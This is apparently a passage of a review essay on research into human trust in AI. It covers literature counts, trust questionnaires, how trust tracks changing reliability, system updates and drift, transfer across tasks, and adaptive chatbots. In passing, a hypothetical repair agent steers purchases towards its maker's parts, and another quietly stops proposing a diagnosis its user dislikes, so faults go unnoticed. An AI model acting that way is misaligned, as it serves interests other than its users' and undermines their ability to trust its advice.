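Reviewers were already less concerned about how few studies there were than about how poorly the studies fitted together. They complained that researchers measured trust in too many different ways and relied too heavily on small, short experiments, although trust may develop differently over months of work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Lockey and colleagues called the literature on trust in AI fragmented and thought it hard to use as a guide to practice.

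### Counting the studies

Benk and colleagues made the most thorough count. They searched five databases for English-language publications from 2000 to 2023 that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "trust" and a term for measurement, such as "experiment" or "questionnaire". Their list of AI terms was long because disciplines have different names for the same technology. It included "machine learning", "neural network", "recommender system", "autonomous car", "expert system" and every word beginning with "robot". Eight researchers from fields such as psychology, marketing and computer science checked the terms.

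The search found 15,144 records. Two investigators screened titles and abstracts, removed duplicates, read 1,478 articles in full and kept 1,156. Each included article had to measure how much human participants trusted the AI itself. They excluded studies that measured only reliance, a general tendency to trust, or trust in the company behind the system.

Benk and colleagues also meant to exclude traditional automation because it does not learn, but some of the 1,156 articles probably concern machines that don't learn. Robots and expert systems often run on rules written by people, and Benk and colleagues mention a 2002 system for automated fault management in a simulated spacecraft. Excluding such articles would lower the total, but it is very unlikely to leave only a handful.

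The number of articles grew steadily from 2011 to 2018 and jumped in 2021. Growth then slowed in 2022 and 2023, which Benk and colleagues interpret as a peak and a possible sign of stagnation. That interpretation is doubtful, because the number of articles can still rise when growth slows. As a cruder measure of interest, they also report that a Google Scholar search for "trust in AI" returned 157 results for all years up to 2017, 1,140 for 2018 to 2020 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023. Part of that rise is a change in vocabulary, since an author studying the same kind of system in 2005 might have called it a decision aid.

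None of this shows whether automation or AI has the larger literature. Benk and colleagues excluded automation before counting, so their 1,156 articles cover only AI. That figure isn't comparable with the 127 experiments on automation that Hoff and Bashir reviewed, because Hoff and Bashir covered only twelve years, ending in 2013, and chose their studies differently.

The number of papers covered varies just as much among reviews of trust in AI. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues) covers 23 empirical studies. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak and colleagues, 2021) covers 83 articles from 2005 to 2020, all on people who make decisions with advice from an algorithm. Knickrehm, Voss and Barton (2023) searched abstracts for "trust" and "artificial intelligence" and collected 3,356 articles from 1986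 to 2022, including articles whose authors had not run a study. The largest total is about 146 times the smallest, and most of the difference must come from what each team chose to look for.

A fair comparison would apply the same rules to the same databases and years, searching once with terms for automation and once with terms for AI. Someone would still have to decide how to classify robots and driverless cars, and that decision could easily change the result.

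None of these counts goes beyond 2023, so they include little of the research on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. These models had only begun to appear among the keywords in Benk and colleagues' collection. We can't tell from the counts how much the literature has grown since then, or whether the newer studies have better theory behind them.

### Old theory in new fields

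The change of discipline is clearer than the change in volume. Only 34 of the 1,156 articles, or 3.0%, came from human factors and ergonomics, the field that began this research. Technology-focused fields such as computer science, robotics and human-computer interaction produced 57.8%. A human-factors researcher who publishes at a robotics conference presumably counts under robotics, so the 3.0% may understate how many people with that training took part.

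The newer fields kept citing automation research. Benk and colleagues listed the ten works cited most often in the articles they examined, and Lee and See's review came first. That review and Parasuraman and Riley's article were the two most cited works in every period they examined. The list also includes a meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues (2011), a questionnaire for automated systems by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (2000), and Davis's Technology Acceptance Model (1989), which explains people's willingness to use a technology by how useful and easy to use they find it.

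| Work | What it was written about | Share of the 1,156 articles citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and See | Trust in automation at work | 25.9% |
| Hancock and colleagues | Trust in robots | 16.4% |
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Trust between people in organisations | 14.5% |
| Jian and colleagues | Measuring trust in automated systems | 13.5% |
| Hoff and Bashir | Causes of trust in automation | 12.1% |
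| Davis | Acceptance of information technology | 10.6% |
| Parasuraman and Riley | Use, misuse and disuse of automation | 10.0% |

The shares overlap because an article can cite several of these works. About three-quarters of the articles do not cite Lee and See, which is a lot for the leading work on the subject.

Because a paper can cite a theory without using it, Benk and colleagues read 128 of the most cited articles, five to ten from each discipline, to find out what researchers did with the theory. Fifty-six articles measured trust without using a theoretical model of it. Another 38 extended some other model to include trust in a technology, usually Davis's model or a descendant of it. Both were designed to predict whether people will adopt a system, not whether they should. Only six articles drew explicit hypotheses about trust in AI from a theory of trust.

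The most cited article in the collection, with more than 9,000 citations by May 2023, contains little theory. In it, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions by a machine-learning model. They did not define trust. They asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or recorded which of several classifiers participants chose. By Lee and See's definitions, choosing a classifier is closer to reliance than to trust. Choi and Ji (2015) adapted statements from research on online shopping to ask people about driverless cars, and Zanker (2012) asked users of a program that recommended spa resorts whether they trusted its information. All three studies report results about "trust", but they measured it so differently that it would be unwise to average the results.

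Zhang and colleagues (2020) made more use of the theory. Drawing on Lee and See's work, they argued that people would calibrate their trust better if an algorithm displayed its confidence and explained its advice. They recorded how often participants agreed with the algorithm or switched to its answer. Yet Benk and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues did not return to Lee and See when discussing the results, so readers learn whether the design worked but not whether the theory needs changing.

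Studies without theory can still be useful. A designer who wants to know whether a new display raises people's trust in a diagnostic tool can test that without a model of trust. Benk and colleagues accept the value of exploratory work, but object that most of the field's work is still exploratory after more than two decades. The sample of 128 articles may make the field look better or worse than it is, because it favours older articles, which have had time to gather citations, and articles like the one on LIME that people cite for reasons other than trust. It is good evidence of what the influential studies did, but weaker evidence about the other thousand.

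The influential AI studies kept the definitions and citations of automation research more faithfully than its experimental designs. They dropped repeated trust ratings, which had served the older research well. John Lee and Moray had asked participants for a rating after every trial, but in Benk and colleagues' sample, 88 of the 128 articles measured trust only once, and 108 contained a single study. One rating cannot show whether trust is rising, falling or recovering from an error. This matters more for a learning system than for a pump, because the system may change as well as the person.

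Vereschak and colleagues also found that researchers often did not build a definition of trust into their experimental protocols, which made results easy to overclaim and hard to compare. For example, an experimenter can quote Lee and See on uncertainty and vulnerability, then give participants a task in which they have nothing to lose and so no need to trust.

### The questionnaire that everyone borrowed

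Researchers often measure trust in AI with the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. It was the most common choice in Benk and colleagues' sample, where 17 articles used it. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) examined 173 experiments on trust in automation, robots and computers up to June 2021 and found that 21.7% used the questionnaire. Many conclusions about trust in AI therefore depend on whether it measures trust well.

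Jian and colleagues started from 176 words related to trust and distrust rather than from a theory of trust, and narrowed the list to 30. University students then judged how these words related to trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems. Jian and colleagues grouped the words using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar items, and turned the groups into twelve statements. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive".

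This was a sensible way to find out what ordinary people mean by trust because it did not assume the answer, whereas Muir had assumed one by taking her three expectations from a sociologist. But the cluster analysis drew on only 30 students, and Benk and colleagues note that Jian and colleagues did not validate the finished scale.

Razin and Feigh raise two further objections. One concerns the choice of words for the scale. Jian and colleagues kept words with strong emotional force and dropped more neutral ones, including "competence", "cooperation" and "predictability". Muir and Moray had found that the competence of the automation mattered most to their operators, but no item on this scale asks about it directly. People still use the scale to measure trust in what a machine can do, and its scores correlate well with those of questionnaires that ask about ability. Razin and Feigh find this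 surprising and suspect that respondents interpret words such as "reliable" and "dependable" differently from how the designers intended. If so, the scale may measure confidence in performance reasonably well, but more by chance than because it was designed to.

The other objection is that, according to Razin and Feigh, Jian and colleagues built the final scale from the groups of words that students formed when thinking about people, although they also had the groups for machines. Students grouped "reliability" with honesty, promises, friendship and love when they thought about people, but with "security" when they thought about machines. They grouped "integrity" with "honour" for people but left it on its own for machines, where it may mean something like structural soundness, as in the integrity of a pipe.

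This supports the doubt, raised in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, about whether integrity applies to machines as it does to people. But with only 30 students, some words could have changed groups by chance, so the differences between the groups for people and the groups for machines are also uncertain. Razin and Feigh's objection shows that the scale's foundations are weak, but it doesn't prove that a scale built from the machine groups would have been better.

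### One scale or two?

The questionnaire does well on the most common statistical test. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items. In its standardised form it is

*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. Razin and Feigh consider 0.7 acceptable for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. Studies using the scale by Jian and colleagues have generally found values above 0.85.

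A high alpha does not prove that a scale measures one thing. Suppose the seven favourable statements correlate with one another at 0.6, and so do the five unfavourable ones once their scores are reversed, but a favourable and an unfavourable statement correlate at only 0.1. There are 31 pairs within the two groups and 35 pairs across them, so the average correlation is

*r* = (31 × 0.6 + 35 × 0.1) / 66 = 0.33,

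and alpha comes to 0.86. Two sets of answers that have little to do with each other would pass as a consistent scale. Adding items raises alpha as well. Four items with the same average correlation of about 0.33 would give only 0.67.

Several later studies have found that answers to the twelve statements fall into a favourable and an unfavourable group. Some researchers conclude that distrust is a separate attitude from trust, with its own causes, and that a person can have a lot of both. Benk and colleagues mention a German version of the scale whose authors recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, whereas the English original treats them as opposites. This makes results from the two versions hard to compare, even when participants used the same system.

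The choice matters in practice. Suppose an engineer at the pump plant thinks the repair agent is excellent at finding faults but suspects that it steers orders towards its maker's own parts. She agrees strongly with both the favourable and the unfavourable statements, while a colleague who has hardly used the agent answers in the middle throughout. If their employer reverses the unfavourable scores and adds up all the scores, the two could get the same total, and the employer would miss the engineer's suspicion, which is worth investigating.

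Razin and Feigh are cautious about treating distrust as separate. Unfavourably worded items often group together in this sort of analysis, whatever they are about. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which raises their scores on both kinds of item and makes the two look less like opposites. The scale alone cannot show whether distrust is separate, because all its distrust items are unfavourable and all its trust items are favourable. A researcher would have to add statements that break this pattern, such as "The system never misleads me" and "The system often fails at its job", and test whether people respond to the wording or the meaning. Until someone does this convincingly, it is safer to report the two sets of answers separately, since anyone can combine them later.

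### Sixty-two questionnaires

Many researchers have written their own scales because they were dissatisfied with the existing ones. Razin and Feigh identified 62 questionnaires with more than two items. In about a third of the 173 experiments, researchers wrote a new questionnaire, though they often borrowed questions from others. Another 12.6% of the experiments used a single question and 12.0% used two. More than half of those two-question studies asked about trust and self-confidence, as John Lee and Moray did in their pasteurisation plant research.

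Nearly half of the 62 questionnaires have had little or no testing. Razin and Feigh found no analysis of reliability or validity for 24% of them, and only Cronbach's alpha for another 24%. Questionnaires that divide trust into several factors did better than those that treat it as one thing. Even Muir's scale, which 8% of the experiments used, has had little formal testing, and the early studies behind it had six to twelve participants each. Razin and Feigh no longer recommend it.

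Research on trust between people also measures trust inconsistently. Razin and Feigh cite a 2011 review of questionnaires in which McEvily and Tortoriello found that about 60% of studies had made up their own measure. Researchers studying AI inherited the habit of making new scales along with the theory. They had less excuse for it, because when the scale changes, it is impossible to tell whether people trust a new system more or just answered easier questions.

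Razin and Feigh believe that the questionnaires overlap more than their vocabulary suggests. They matched the factors across the better-tested ones and then combined the statistical results of 15 studies. In the resulting model, a person's general faith in technology and prior familiarity with similar systems shape what Razin and Feigh call a shared mental model, which is roughly how well the person thinks the system understands what she wants from it. Three kinds of trust follow. Capability-based trust is the belief that the system can do the job, affective trust is the belief that it supports the person's goals, and structural trust is the belief that it will keep to rules and norms. These resemble the ability, benevolence and integrity that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe.

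All three correlate with overall trust to a similar degree. The partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after allowing for other factors, was 0.47 for capability, 0.40 for structural trust and 0.37 for affective trust. Measuring only what people think of a system's performance therefore leaves out goals and rules, which seem to matter nearly as much, at least in people's answers to questionnaires. Overall trust had a partial correlation of 0.63 with the intention to use the system, which is strong but leaves room for other factors such as workload and perceived risk.

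The model's list of factors is more convincing than the relationships it proposes between them. Of the 29 relationships, 15 come from a single source and five from two. Only nine have three or more sources, and the results vary widely for seven of those. In a few cases, one study reverses the direction of influence that the others suggest. Razin and Feigh acknowledge these problems but still describe the model as a consensus, which overstates the agreement. The evidence also comes from very different settings, including online shops, driverless cars and service robots. People who choose a product on a website can leave if they dislike it, while a control-room operator usually has to keep working with the system her employer bought.

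### What is in short supply

Benk and colleagues' count shows that researchers have not neglected trust in AI altogether. Chiou's observation may have been fair about her own subject, people working in teams with autonomous systems, and Konaev and colleagues apply it specifically to such teams in part of their report. There may still be few studies of soldiers working with autonomous drones, for example, but the much broader claim that there are few studies of trust in AI had become untenable by 2023 at the latest.

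The other criticism, that researchers study AI with theory and measures made for something else, is better supported, although older theory and measures can still suit AI. Lee and See's definition of trust does not depend on how a machine arrives at its output, so it applies to a classifier as readily as to an alarm. The difficulty begins when researchers turn the definition into questions and decide when to ask them.

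Suppose the technician at the plant fills in the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues for each of her three devices. She can easily rate "The system is dependable" for the alarm. For the classifier, she must average over worn bearings, which it nearly always recognises, and blocked inlets, which it often does not. She must also decide whether to rate this month's version or the one she has known all year. For the agent, she must weigh its diagnoses against its purchases. She can still choose a number each time, and the twelve answers may even be consistent enough for an excellent Cronbach's alpha. But no item covers what the system is good at, whether it has changed, or how it would handle a case nobody has seen, so two technicians with the same score may expect quite different things of it.

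The scale can still show that one group likes or suspects a system more than another group does. But it isn't detailed enough to show whether that trust is calibrated, which was the original purpose of studying trust in automation.

The field also has too few longer studies in realistic settings. Glikson and Woolley called for them in 2020, as did Vereschak and colleagues in 2021, and Benk and colleagues then found that most of the influential articles had measured trust only once. This shortage and the shortage of suitable theory reinforce each other. Researchers with no theory of how trust should change after an update have little reason to measure it again, and they cannot test such a theory without repeated measurements.

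## What happens to trust when a system's reliability changes over time and across tasks?

Someone who calibrates her trust in a machine by experience assumes that it has one level of reliability, which lasts long enough for her to learn it. Many experiments have held reliability constant or switched it between only two levels, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did. The reliability of the pump plant's classifier may change after every monthly update and differ for each type of fault.

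### How long an old record lasts

Suppose a technician knows nothing about the classifier at first and treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform or Beta(1,1) prior. If she then sees *s* correct diagnoses in *n* trials and believes that the reliability is constant, her best estimate is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 90 correct diagnoses in 100 trials, she estimates 91/102, or 0.89. Then, without telling her, the engineers release an update that cuts the reliability to 0.70. The classifier gets 14 of the next 20 cases right, exactly as one would expect, but her estimate falls only to 105/122, or 0.86. To find out when we can expect it to reach 0.75, we solve

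(91 + 0.7*m*) / (102 + *m*) = 0.75,

which gives *m* = 290 further trials. If repair crews confirm 30 diagnoses a month, this will take nearly ten months, and the engineers will have retrained the classifier several more times by then. The technician's arithmetic is correct. Her mistake is to assume that all the trials came from the same machine.

A colleague gives each trial only 0.95 times the weight of the one after it. If his estimate is 0.90 before the update, its expected value *m* trials later is

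0.70 + 0.20 × 0.95^*m*,

which reaches 0.75 after about 27 trials. He pays for this speed when nothing changes. While the reliability stays at 0.90, his estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.03 for an average of 100 equally weighted trials. A few unlucky cases will sometimes convince him that a perfectly stable classifier has got worse.

A technician who discards the old record and starts again would estimate 15/22, or 0.68, after the same 20 trials. However, an estimate from 20 trials can easily be off by ten percentage points, and if the update changed very little, she has discarded 100 useful trials. Whether she does better than a technician who keeps the old record depends on how often the system changes, which neither can tell from the screen. Announcing the update would help more than either method.

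### How people follow a change

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these methods resembles the way people learn. It reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that its next answer would be correct. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one condition it alternated between 95% and 55% every forty ships, and in another it fell from 90% to 30% and later recovered. The students' estimates moved towards the true figure, but they lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. Whether the aid's latest answer was right also had a large effect on the estimates.

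Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each of the 240 students' estimates. One gave all past trials equal weight, like the first technician. Another was the delta rule,

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With *α* at 0.05, this is the colleague who discounts each older trial by 0.95. It also resembles John Lee and Moray's equation, in which part of the trust from one trial carries over to the next.

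The model that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions combines two delta rules, one slow and one fast. A person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. Among students whose aid began at 90% reliability in the first experiment, the average slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. Suppose someone with these values has both estimates at 0.90 when the aid makes an error. The slow estimate falls to 0.87 and the fast one to 0.59. The gap is just below the threshold, so she reports 0.87. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 0.85 and 0.38, and she reports 0.38. One correct answer then raises the fast estimate to 0.60, and she reports 0.85 again.

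The averages illustrate how an estimate can hold steady, collapse and recover within three cases, though possibly no individual student followed them exactly. Such changes are partly sensible for someone using an updated system. Two errors in a row are nine times as likely at a reliability of 0.70 as at 0.90, so they are a fair warning that reliability may have fallen, but a single correct answer is a poor reason to dismiss that warning.

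The best model overall did not describe every student. For 83% of the students, one model or another was clearly best. Among these, the model with equal weights was best for at most 9% in any condition, while a model with no learning was best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. The 47% came from the condition in which reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for forty ships, the same fall as in the technician's case. The experimenters had told these students that the aid's historical reliability was 90%, which may have encouraged some to disregard what they saw.

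The students also learned the right answer after every ship, feedback that many workers lack. The technician learns whether a diagnosis was right only when a crew opens the pump, and crews rarely open pumps that the classifier labels healthy. She may therefore notice an increase in false alarms long before an increase in missed faults.

### When a more accurate system leads to worse decisions

An update that improves a system can also do harm. People who work with a system long enough learn how often it fails and in which cases, and the improved version may fail in different cases. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call this the problem of compatibility with the user's prior experience in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. An update is compatible to the extent that it avoids new errors in cases the old version got right.

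Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 typical cases, and a user has learned exactly which 20 it gets wrong. She does those 20 herself, correctly, and accepts the system's answer in the others, so together they make no mistakes. An update then raises the system's accuracy to 85%. If the update corrects five of the 20 errors and changes nothing else, the user can carry on as before and still make no mistakes, though she will do five cases by hand that she could have left to the system.

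Another update with the same accuracy might correct all 20 old errors but introduce 15 new ones. The user would still do the old 20 cases herself, although the system now gets them right, and would accept the 15 new wrong answers. The system's error rate would fall from 20% to 15%, but the team's would rise from zero to 15%. She couldn't tell from the accuracy figure which of the two updates she had received.

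*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop version of the research, describes an experiment with these accuracy levels. People worked with a classifier for 150 rounds, and the researchers replaced it with the more accurate version at round 75. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but incompatible updates made it worse even though the classifier had become more accurate.

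Participants also learned a classifier's pattern of errors more easily when the pattern depended on few conditions and involved no randomness. An incompatible update presumably does the most harm to people who have learned the pattern well, since those who never discovered it have little to unlearn. The experiment measured team performance, which depends on reliance, so it does not show whether people trusted the new version less. If they trusted it just as much as the old one, they would have kept accepting its answers in the cases where it had become unreliable, which would explain the damage.

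Bansal and colleagues also examined three high-stakes classification tasks and found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates. Training a classifier on more data generally makes it more accurate, but nothing in the usual procedure rewards it for staying right where it was right before. They therefore added a penalty for new errors. In outline, training then minimises

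ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on the cases that the old version got right,

where loss measures how wrong the answers are and *λ* sets the importance of compatibility. Raising *λ* produces fewer new errors but can cost some overall accuracy. The plant might reasonably prefer a classifier that is right 83% of the time and fails where the technicians expect it to over an 85% classifier whose failures they must discover again.

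*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by adapting the penalty to each user, since a new error matters most to someone who often meets that kind of case. In one test, the "users" were groups of people in a dataset, such as husbands, wives and unmarried people. Choosing the best version of the method for each group improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average. The gain was 60.5% for wives but 3.9% for people recorded as someone's child, and some versions made the average trade-off worse. The test evaluated the training method without anyone using the system, so it doesn't show how people would respond.

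This research on updates covered classifiers, for which an engineer can list the cases that changed from right to wrong. The idea is harder to apply to a chatbot. A penalty for new errors helps only if someone can recognise them, and people ask a chatbot an open-ended range of questions and may disagree about whether an answer got worse.

### Drift without an update

A system can also become less reliable without anyone changing it. One cause is concept drift, in which the relationship between a system's inputs and the right answers changes after training. Suppose the plant installs a new make of pump whose healthy bearings vibrate as worn ones used to. The classifier, trained on the old recordings, would label these healthy bearings "worn bearing". Rule-based automation can go out of date too. If the new bearings normally ran at 95 °C, the plant's alarm would sound all day. But an engineer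 could find that fault by reading the alarm's threshold, whereas the classifier has no such setting to read.

The mix of cases can change as well, and some engineers count this as drift while others use a separate name. Recall that the classifier gets 95% of worn bearings and 60% of blocked inlets right. If 80% of the faults are worn bearings, its overall reliability is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

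If the plant starts pumping a dirtier liquid and 70% of the faults are now blocked inlets, the figure becomes

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705.

When the mix of faults changes, the classifier's overall accuracy can change even though it is as good at each kind of fault as before. A technician who knows only its overall record must then relearn how much to trust it, while one who has tracked its record on each kind of fault does not. Lee and See call how finely trust follows differences in capability "resolution", and high resolution therefore also protects people against this kind of change over time.

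Strickland and colleagues note that weather can similarly alter the reliability of air traffic control systems that resolve conflicts between aircraft. Konaev and colleagues give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software had recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulations, but it dealt poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as those walking alongside a bicycle. Its reliability differed between the test and the road rather than changing over time, but this kind of difference misleads people in the same way. A good record in one set of conditions is weak evidence of reliability in another unless someone has checked that the conditions are alike.

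Konaev and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat an AI system's trustworthiness as permanent, partly because some advanced systems are designed to keep modifying themselves in use. Retraining is a common remedy for drift, but it brings back the problem that Bansal and colleagues found, because the classifier's record then describes an earlier version. If the engineers don't retrain the classifier, its record gradually stops matching current conditions in the plant.

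### Can a system adapt and remain predictable?

In *Trust but Verify*, the philosophers Roff and Danks (2018) see a deeper conflict between adaptation and trust in autonomous weapons. They argue that one type of trust depends only on judging that something is predictable or reliable. It suits all kinds of artefacts, such as a soldier's rifle. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to respond to changing circumstances, which makes its behaviour hard to predict on a complex battlefield. The ability that makes the weapon useful therefore weakens the soldier's grounds for trusting it as she trusts her rifle. Roff and Danks think she would need a different type of trust, closer to the trust between people.

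*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides for a talk, separates planning-autonomy from learning-autonomy. Both make a system's next action harder to predict, but only learning puts test results out of date. A system that plans may act differently in every situation without changing, so engineers can run the same version through thousands of simulated battles. If it also learns in the field, the version the soldier uses is no longer the one they tested.

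The argument is less convincing for systems in which only the result matters. A thermostat switches a heater on and off at irregular times to keep the room at a steady temperature. The plant's manager may not know which supplier the repair agent will choose, yet be confident that the pump will be running by Friday. Adaptation has made the agent's results more predictable, even though its actions are now harder to predict. But people care intensely about how a weapon acts, not only the result, because winning the battle would not excuse an attack on the wrong target.

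Even the manager needs evidence to justify her confidence about Friday. She gets it by watching the agent succeed in many different situations, more than she would need to see for a thermostat. Frequent updates to the agent leave her less time to observe these successes.

### From one task to another

People who use one system for several jobs must also judge how well its success at one job predicts its success at the others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a study of this with 240 adults in the United States. Each worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

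Participants did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks was random. In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right next time. They also gave a rating before each task, when they had no experience of the assistant in that task.

When a person's last rating in one task was ten points higher, their first rating in the next task was three to four points higher, depending on the statistical model. If one person finishes the picture questions with a rating of 85, another finishes the grammar task at 35, and both then turn to planning trips, we would expect the first person's initial rating for trip planning to be about 15 to 22 points higher, even though the assistant is equally good at planning trips for both.

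Some of this correlation could come from people who give high ratings to everything, and the model that partly allows for this habit gives the lower figure. When Biswas and colleagues left the earlier ratings out of the model, the assistant's actual accuracy in one task predicted the first rating in the next. This is better evidence, because the tasks came in random order and so participants' rating habits cannot explain it.

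Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any transfer between unrelated tasks as irrational. A pupil who does well in physics is more likely to do well in chemistry than one we know nothing about, and the same may be true of AI systems. Suppose that accuracy on two tasks varies equally widely between systems, with a correlation of *ρ*. Each extra point of accuracy on one task should then raise our expectation for the other by *ρ* points. If *ρ* were 0.3 or 0.4 for the systems people use, the participants' transfer would have been about right.

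Transferring expectations from one task to another misled people in the experiment because the researchers had fixed the accuracies, so an excellent record with pictures could only be followed by worse performance. The study is good evidence that people transfer their expectations, but whether they transfer too much in ordinary life depends on how much the accuracy of real systems varies between tasks. Biswas and colleagues chose the figures of 30%, 60% and 90% to match the order of difficulty in published tests, not to measure any current model. They acknowledge that real accuracy also varies with the wording of a request, the context and the user's expertise.

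If a system is as uneven as the simulated assistant, a single belief about its overall accuracy can cause both overreliance and disuse. A person who expects the assistant to be 60% accurate on every task is right on average. If she gets half of the grammar questions right by herself, she will hand them to the assistant, which gets only 30% right. She will answer the picture questions herself if she gets 75% of them right, even though the assistant gets 90%.

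Experience within a task corrected such beliefs, but slowly. Participants changed their ratings in the right direction, by about half as much as Bayes' rule required. The researchers calculated the required change from participants' earlier predictions of how one correct or one incorrect answer would affect their rating. For example, if someone's predictions implied that her starting belief of 80% was as firm as if she had already seen ten cases, an error should lower it by 80/11, or about seven points. People in her position typically lowered it by three or four. This comparison may exaggerate their caution, because people who overestimated how much one answer would sway them would seem too slow to change even if they reacted sensibly.

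Slow updating also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that students gave a lot of weight to the aid's latest answer. The length of the experiments may explain part of the difference. Biswas and colleagues stopped each task after ten trials, while the students classified 120 or 160 ships. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and believes that reliability is constant should give the tenth trial a weight of 1/12 and the hundredth a weight of 1/102. A person who always gives the latest trial a weight of 0.03 will therefore react too little for about the first thirty trials and too much after that.

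Participants who thought the assistant was more accurate let it answer more often. Among those who thought it equally accurate, people with more confidence in themselves let it answer less often, as John Lee's comparison of trust with self-confidence would predict. Before they had any evidence, participants rated the assistant about eight points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Those who knew more about AI also gave higher first ratings, so teaching people about AI may not make them more wary of it.

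A loss of trust in one machine can also spread to others. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues) reports an experiment in which people supervised several drones that gave recommendations. In one condition all the drones were perfectly reliable, and in another a single drone was right only 70% of the time. Among people who received feedback about the drones' performance, those with a faulty drone appropriately trusted it least. But they also trusted the perfect drones less, and checked them more, than people who had no faulty drone.

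Biswas and colleagues cite a similar finding by Richardson and colleagues, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. This caution makes sense if the systems share a manufacturer or a model, because they may share a fault. A user who cannot tell whether they share one has to guess how far to generalise from one system's failures.

### When the system adapts to its user

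A system can also change because of the person using it. Some chatbots now keep a memory of past conversations, so their behaviour depends partly on what the user has told them. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that a user at interaction 500 is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one she used at interaction 10, partly because of her own behaviour. This can happen without retraining. If the software saves notes about her and adds them to the model's input, the same model will produce different answers for her than for her neighbour.

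Her neighbour's experience is then a weaker guide to what to expect, and so is an accuracy figure from tests of a chatbot with no memory. Fabes and colleagues add that the provider may update the model without telling users. If the answers change, she may not be able to tell whether an update caused it or something she said in March.

Adaptation can also raise trust without making a system more accurate. Suppose the plant's repair agent records which diagnoses the technician accepts and favours those in future. She tends to reject "blocked inlet" because checking an inlet means draining the pump, so the agent proposes it less often. She then accepts more of its diagnoses and trusts it more each time she agrees, but more blockages go unnoticed. In the first example, the technician only estimated the classifier's reliability, well or badly, whereas here her trust and the diagnoses she accepts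 also help determine how reliable the agent becomes.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Fabes and colleagues offer a framework without new data. They cite Skjuve and colleagues, who followed users of the companion chatbot Replika and found that their trust and openness grew over time. Such a study cannot easily separate changes in the users from changes in the chatbot. Fabes and colleagues also describe a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who began with more trust later showed more dependence. The researchers compared text with voice, and also compared different kinds of conversation, so the results do not isolate the effect of memory.

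de Visser and colleagues hope to make mutual adaptation useful. They want people and machines to adjust continuously to each other's beliefs, attitudes and behaviour so that trust matches trustworthiness and the team performs well. When a person trusts the machine too much, it would lower her expectations, and when she trusts it too little, it would try to repair the relationship. They acknowledge that reviews have found such methods only sometimes effective.

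To choose between them, the system must estimate both the technician's trust and its own reliability. A wrong estimate of its reliability could be worse than no adaptation. For example, if an update made the system less accurate but it still used its old accuracy figure, it would try to correct the technician's doubts even though they were justified.

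## Do explanations and fluent language help people judge an AI system?

People who cannot keep track of a system's reliability might try to judge it by how it works instead. An engineer can do this with the pump plant's alarm by reading its threshold, but not with the fault classifier. If the classifier is a neural network, she can print its weights, perhaps millions of them, but no single weight stands for "worn bearing", and almost all of them affect every label. Computer scientists call such a system opaque, or a black box.

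Some trained models are easy to follow, such as a decision tree with three questions, but many of the most accurate classifiers are opaque. This makes it hard to tell whether they score well on a test for a good reason. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate with the outcome the model had to predict. A model that used the numbers would do well in tests on that data and badly on new patients, and a doctor who saw only its predictions would struggle to find out why. People can't judge an opaque model by its process, so only two of Lee and See's three grounds for trust remain, performance and purpose.

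### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, leaves the black box closed. Suppose a classifier decides whether a post in an online discussion is about atheism or Christianity. LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of "atheism". It then fits a much simpler model, *g*, to these results by minimising

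Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

Here *z* is a copy, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's estimate, and *π*(*z*) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The simple model adds up a number for each word present, and it is limited to a few words so that a person can read it.

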